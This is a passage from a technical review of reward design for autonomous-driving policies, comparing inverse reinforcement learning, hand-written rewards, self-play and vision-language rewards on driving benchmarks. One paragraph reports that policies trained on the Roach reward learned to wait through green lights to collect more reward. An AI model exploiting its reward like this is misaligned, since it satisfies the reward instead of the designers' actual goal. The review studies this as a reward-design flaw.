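Some recent work uses the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for something else. In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes camera images and outputs a path for the car. They trained it first to imitate human driving, then with reinforcement learning using a "reward world model", which they say they built through IRL.

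The reward model doesn't infer what human drivers want, however. The researchers ran many different paths through a simulator called NAVSIM, which grades each one by written rules, such as whether the car caused a collision, left the road or ran a red light. They then trained the reward model to predict these grades by minimising

Σ w |predicted grade − simulator's grade|,

where w is the fixed weight of each rule. Human recordings supplied some of the paths but none of the grades. This is ordinary supervised learning, and its purpose is to replace a slow simulator with a fast approximation. Ambiguity in the sense used here doesn't arise, because the simulator states the reward for every path.

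The results are still useful because they show what happens when a policy trains on a learned reward. The test used 136 difficult scenes, separate from the training scenes. The benchmark's overall score combines the rules that the reward model had learned with one that it hadn't.

| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Did the reward model include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision at fault | 98.3 | 96.9 | Yes |
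| Staying on the road | 92.4 | 91.3 | Yes |
| Time to collision | 97.1 | 96.2 | Yes |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 | Yes |
| Comfort between successive plans | 76.0 | 72.4 | No |
| Overall score | 74.4 | 74.9 | – |

After reinforcement learning, the car made much more progress but became slightly less safe. It also became less comfortable by the one measure missing from the reward. The overall gain was small, at half a point, and depended on the weight given to imitation in training. With a weight of 0.5 the score was 74.9, but with 0.1 it was 73.4, lower than before reinforcement learning.

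*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) combines the two sources of information. It learns a cost for the places the car could reach, using what the expert did, the risk of collision and whether the car would leave the road to decide which places should cost less. The paper criticises maximum entropy IRL for learning costs only indirectly, from how likely the expert's behaviour is. Labels for collisions and for leaving the road add information that recordings of good drivers lack, since these drivers hardly ever do either. The labels can show that a crash is bad, but not whether a driver prefers speed or the left lane.

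### Drivers who want different things

All the driving rewards above either average over many drivers or come from very few. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is an average over the people in the data. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (2020) learns a distribution of cost functions instead of a single one. On synthetic and real driving data, the method captured the variety of behaviour better than the alternatives, and the driving styles it found matched those that participants in a user study saw. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues learned rewards from recordings of everyday car-following and found that these could represent individual drivers' preferences.

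At Delft, Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, takes a different approach and lets the designer decide which kind of driver the car should resemble. The demonstrations come from computer programs, not people, because Koev wanted to know the true reward. Each program maximises

cos α × (its own progress) + sin α × (its effect on its neighbours).

The angle α is 0 degrees for a selfish driver, 45 for a balanced one and 90 for an altruistic one. The training data contain equal numbers of each.

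Koev's method builds on IQ-Learn, which learns Q-values directly and then computes the reward as Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. Koev adds a penalty for the squared difference between this reward and a target that the designer computes from a chosen angle. Setting the penalty's weight to zero gives plain IQ-Learn, so this study does vary the disambiguating step on its own.

The first test used a tiny crossroads with one other car. Plain IQ-Learn waited four steps before crossing. With the penalty, the car crossed at once under the selfish target, waited one step under the balanced target and waited four under the altruistic target. In a larger grid with random traffic, plain IQ-Learn stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when the road was empty. With the balanced target, the car gave way only when others were near, and Koev measured the angle of its behaviour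 at 39 degrees, close to the intended 45. The selfish target gave −42 degrees instead of 0, which means the car harmed its neighbours instead of only ignoring them. Koev also reports that the penalty steered the policy successfully in a more realistic intersection simulator.

These experiments show that a designer can choose among conflicting driving styles, and that plain IQ-Learn may learn a bad compromise between them. They are weaker evidence about ambiguity, which arises when too many rewards explain the demonstrations. Here some drivers rush and others wait, so no single driver's reward explains them all. The penalty also uses the same two quantities that generated the demonstrations, so the designer supplies most of the answer. With human drivers, someone would first have to define "effect on neighbours" correctly.

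Koev tested each policy in the kind of environment that produced its demonstrations, and the learned rewards may not suit other environments. The penalty's target is the discounted total reward from each step onwards, rather than the immediate reward, because the total is closer in scale to the Q-values. This total already includes the effects of what the traffic in the demonstrations did next. If a new policy were trained on it in different traffic, its reward would still include those effects.

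### Other roads and other traffic

In a 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues warn that recovered rewards "may not transfer across different road geometries or traffic densities", but they cite no experiment for this. Hu and colleagues also list generalisation, safety and interpretability among the persistent problems of IRL in driving systems that map sensor data directly to actions.

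For road geometry, there is some indirect support. The Volkswagen planner needed different weights on straights and bends, and the errors of Wu and colleagues' three feature-based methods more than tripled in free driving at a new merge. But in the recordings of pairs, the error of their own method rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. Rahmani and colleagues themselves describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which personalised rewards generalised to unseen conditions.

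A larger error at a new merge doesn't prove that the reward failed to transfer. The new road may be harder to predict, its drivers may have different habits, or the sampler may suit it less well. Relearning the reward from recordings of the new merge would help separate these explanations. If the error stayed near 0.74 metres, the old reward was not the problem. If it fell back towards 0.21 metres, the old reward had transferred badly, though this wouldn't show whether the cause was ambiguity or a real difference between the drivers.

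The warning about traffic density rests mainly on theory, such as the earlier result about drivers who keep risk below a limit. None of the above studies of recorded human driving deliberately changed traffic density between training and testing. The Volkswagen recordings left out moving traffic, and DriveIRL trained and drove in the same busy district.

AIRL would be a natural method for such a test because it tries to separate the reward from the shaping that depends on the old dynamics. Rahmani and colleagues mention two groups that have applied it to motorway driving. One added hand-written rewards to make training more stable, and the other recovered rewards that describe different driving styles. The review reports no results from either group on roads or in traffic unlike those in the demonstrations.

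## Driving policies trained without a reward learned from demonstrations

An engineer with a good simulator could write a reward by hand and let a policy learn by trial and error. Because the engineer chose the reward, there is no ambiguity to resolve. Whether learning a reward for driving is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how well policies trained with handwritten rewards drive.

### Rewards written by hand

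Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward a car for little besides moving along its route. At each step the reward is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. Each p is 1 unless the car is breaking a soft rule, such as the speed limit, and then it is lower. A collision ends the drive, so the car also loses whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light. If a car covers 0.2 per cent of its route in one step while speeding, and the factor for speeding is 0.5, it earns 0.1.

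Earlier driving rewards usually summed several terms. Roach, a popular planner from 2021, rewards a car for matching a target speed, position and heading set by hand-written rules. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a stationary car earns a steady reward. Some policies learned to sit through the short green light and collect more reward at the next red one. Under CaRL's reward, the whole route is worth 100 however long the car takes, so waiting earns no extra reward.

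CaRL's simpler reward gives a policy less guidance early in training than Roach's does. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO in the CARLA simulator. With batches of 256 steps, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34 and CaRL's to 21. With batches of 1,024 steps, Roach's led to 2 and CaRL's to 38. So even between two hand-written rewards, which one produces the better policy can depend on the batch size. Large batches also make it practical to run many simulators in parallel, and with 300 million steps of experience CaRL reached 64. A rule-based planner that knew in advance which hazards would appear scored 73.

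*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses a more detailed reward,

r = h + g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆)/110.

Here h is the penalty for a serious error. It is −1 for a collision and has a base value of −2 for leaving the road. Either error ends the drive and cancels the other two terms for that step. The bonus g is 0.5, given once, when the car reaches its goal. The six q scores run from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lanes, distance from the lane's centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. The formula multiplies them, so a comfortable ride can't make up for tailgating. A drive lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so a perfect one has a total reward of 1.5.

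The policy trained on this reward starts from random behaviour. It trains in 922,703 scenes from the nuPlan recordings for about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, with up to 196,608 simulated worlds running at once. It never copies the human driver's actions, but it still depends partly on human driving, because its training goals are places the driver went on to reach.

At test time the policy can also search. It samples alternatives to its preferred action, simulates each for five steps and adds an estimate of the reward still to come. It switches only if the best alternative scores higher than the preferred action by a fixed margin.

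### Comparison with imitation

The table compares these policies with others on two sets of nuPlan scenes. Val14 has 1,118 scenes, mostly ordinary driving. Test14-hard has 272 scenes, selected because the rule-based planner PDM-Closed did badly in them, which partly explains that planner's low scores there. The first score in each pair is for traffic that replays the recording, and the second is for traffic that reacts.

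| Planner | How it was made | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's drive | – | 93.5 / 80.3 | 86.0 / 68.8 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 / 77.0 | 69.7 / 61.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 / 82.8 | 76.0 / 69.2 |
| CaRL | Hand-written reward | 91.3 / 90.6 | – |
| DriveZero's policy | Hand-written reward | 95.2 / 94.3 | 90.0 / 89.2 |
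| DriveZero's policy with search | Hand-written reward | 95.5 / 94.5 | 91.1 / 89.2 |

(CaRL's scores are its authors' own. DriveZero's comparison lists it about 2.5 points higher, without explaining the difference.)

With a third set of scenes included, DriveZero's policy averaged 93.01, or 93.57 with search, while the human's replayed drive averaged 83.1. Much of that gap comes from the reactive tests, where a replayed drive is at a disadvantage. In the tests with replayed traffic, the human averaged 91.2 and the policy with search averaged 94.2.

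Other recent systems have produced similar results. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) trains by self-play, in which the policy also drives the other cars in the scene. Without demonstrations, it scored 94.19 on Val14, compared with 92.28 for the best earlier planner trained by imitation. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a policy trained only by self-play beat the specialised nuPlan planners.

These planners know the exact positions of nearby vehicles. DriveZero also has a version that sees only camera images and learns by copying paths, which allows a more controlled comparison. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the camera version scored 93.92 when it copied human paths and 93.61 when it copied paths from the reward-trained policy. The score rose to 94.41 when the researchers also changed the goals and had the reward-trained policy drive to each new one. The advantage came from generating good driving for situations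 the human never faced, which human recordings can't supply. A policy trained on a learned reward could in principle do the same.

### Training on many rewards at once

An engineer who doesn't know how to weight comfort against speed can train one policy for many weightings. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) does this in a benchmark called BehaviorBench, following an earlier system called GigaFlow. At the start of each episode, every simulated car gets ten random numbers. Eight are reward weights, such as the penalties for collisions and discomfort, and the other two are a speed limit and a minimum time to collision. The policy receives these numbers c along with the state s, and training maximises the discounted total reward, averaged over the random choices of c. Changing c can then change the driving style of the trained policy π(a|s, c) without retraining.

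Distelzweig and colleagues fixed the ten numbers to get a "normal" driver and then changed them one at a time. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. Removing the comfort penalty raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per episode. But cutting the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth made almost no difference, presumably because the other terms already keep the car aligned. If this car were the expert, we could learn very little about that weight from its recordings, even though the weight could matter on roads where the other terms don't keep the car aligned.

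The benchmark's main finding is that policies trained by self-play on one fixed reward almost never caused collisions among copies of themselves, but had a collision rate about ten times higher in traffic that followed IDM, the simple car-following rule. This higher rate didn't fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training. The same thing happened with a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and with a more complex one that included comfort and lane-keeping. The policies had overfitted to the behaviour of the other cars in training. Disambiguating a reward wouldn't fix this, because a policy can train on exactly the right reward and still fail when it meets unfamiliar drivers.

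Randomising the weights should help the policy generalise, since it then practises among cars with many driving styles. Distelzweig and colleagues describe GigaFlow's results, which required 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, as highly effective. However, they used their own randomised policy to simulate traffic and left it out of the main comparison of planners, so BehaviorBench doesn't measure how much randomisation improves generalisation.

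### Rewards from vision-language models

Another option is to describe good driving in words and let a model that understands both images and text judge each scene. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, build their reward in three steps:

1. Compare an overhead image of the scene with two sentences, "The road is clear with no car accidents" and "Two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score is half the similarity to the first minus half the similarity to the second.
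2. If a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or similar hazard in the front camera's image, ask a larger model to describe the danger from recent frames. Compare the front image with this description and with the "clear road" sentence, and add the result to the score.
3. Use the total to set a target speed, which is lower when the scene looks more dangerous. The reward is high when the car is near this speed, centred in its lane, pointing along the road and not swaying.

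A collision also carries a large penalty. The language models are used only during training, so they don't delay the trained car's decisions. The reward is still partly hand-written, because the engineer chooses the sentences and everything in the third step.

Huang and colleagues trained policies in one small simulated town and tested three of them in four others. ChatScene-PPO uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and VLM-RL, an earlier method, compares images only with fixed sentences.

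| Method | Success, training town | Mean success, new towns | Mean collision speed, new towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 14.3% | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 6.8% | 11.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 5.8% | 4.9 km/h |

With ten routes per town and three training runs, the success rates in new towns amount to about 17, 8 and 7 successes in 120 attempts. DriveVLM-RL lost its lead in completing routes, but its collisions still happened at the lowest speeds.

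This tests the policies more than the rewards, because nobody trained a new policy in the new towns. All three policies were trained in a single town, which may be enough to explain their low success rates. Huang and colleagues also doubled the number of vehicles in the training town, again without retraining the policies. Success rates fell to 33 per cent for DriveVLM-RL, 27 per cent for VLM-RL and 20 per cent for ChatScene-PPO.

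### Faults in hand-written rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 rewarded the car for following hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane's centre or not changing lanes. Unlike potential shaping rewards, these rewards don't cancel out over a drive, so they can change which policy is best. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from someone driving erratically. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and roads used for tuning.

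Their simplest check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards they could calculate, seven were higher for the crash. For the other two, they calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Even under the stricter one, driving would score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do.

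We can apply the same check to the newer rewards, ignoring discounting as Knox and colleagues do. In CARLA, CaRL's reward gives 50 − 1 = 49 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked, so it fails. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small because a large one can teach a policy early in training never to set off. Under DriveZero's reward, a crash halfway through a drive earns at most 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A parked car could earn up to 1 if it scored perfectly on all six q terms, so this reward can pass. A successful drive earns 1.5, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash in those 22 seconds is below one in four.

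A policy that has learned to avoid nearly all crashes may drive well under either reward, because a safe, complete drive scores highest under both. The size of the penalty matters more when every option carries some risk, for example when deciding whether to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road.

### Scores that resemble the reward

High benchmark scores are also less impressive when the reward resembles the benchmark's score. Jaeger and colleagues designed their reward so that the best policy under it would also be the best under CARLA's driving score. DriveZero's reward covers collisions, comfort, speeding and time to collision, all of which nuPlan also scores. In half of DriveZero's training scenes, the other vehicles follow IDM, as they do in nuPlan's reactive tests. Distelzweig and colleagues say Val14 is so easy that several learned planners lose to one that mostly follows its lane and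 checks for collisions.

The nuPlan benchmark doesn't penalise running a red light, and neither does the reward DriveZero used for the results above. In separate training runs, DriveZero added a red-light term to the reward. The share of scenes in which the car ran a light that the human had obeyed fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent. All six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so an engineer choosing by benchmark score would have removed the term.

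The same problem affects claims that a car drives better than people. On NAVSIM, DriveZero's best camera version scored 95.3 and the human drivers scored 94.8. The humans had perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, while DriveZero scored 99.2, 99.4 and 97.3. DriveZero scored higher on progress, at 92.5 against 87.5. The researchers show scenes in which the human hesitated or stayed stopped although the road ahead was clear. Those drivers may have been needlessly slow, or may have cared about something the benchmark doesn't measure.

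Policies trained on hand-written rewards still drive less like people than some imitation-trained models. On BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, recorded human driving scored 0.80 on a standard measure of realism, and SMART, a model trained by imitation, scored 0.74. The randomised-weight policies scored 0.68 to 0.69, and a policy trained on the simple fixed reward scored 0.64.

### What this means for learned rewards

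None of these studies trained the same policy on both a hand-written reward and one learned from demonstrations while holding the simulator, optimiser and amount of training fixed. The imitation-trained planners in the nuPlan table copy actions or paths, so beating them doesn't show that a policy would beat one trained with IRL. The results show that a car can score very well on nuPlan without a learned reward. When the engineer knows how the car will be scored, inferring a reward from human driving seems an indirect way to get a high score.

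The choice of reward may not explain most of the differences between the planners. Distelzweig and colleagues' policy with the simple reward scored 67 on Val14 with reactive traffic, 27 points below DriveZero's policy. Both policies were trained with hand-written rewards, but the gap between them is more than twice the gap between DriveZero's policy and Diffusion Planner. They also differed in training traffic, simulator and network design, any of which could matter as much as the reward.

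Learning from demonstrations looks more useful for preferences that nobody has written down, such as how much speed a passenger would give up for a smoother ride. A policy trained on many reward weightings would make it easier to test, as proposed earlier, whether a learned reward predicts how the same drivers behave in changed conditions. The engineer could set the ten weights by hand or fit them to recordings from light traffic, with and without a disambiguating step, and then run the same policy in heavy traffic with each set. Only the weights would differ between runs, at least for preferences that ten numbers can express.
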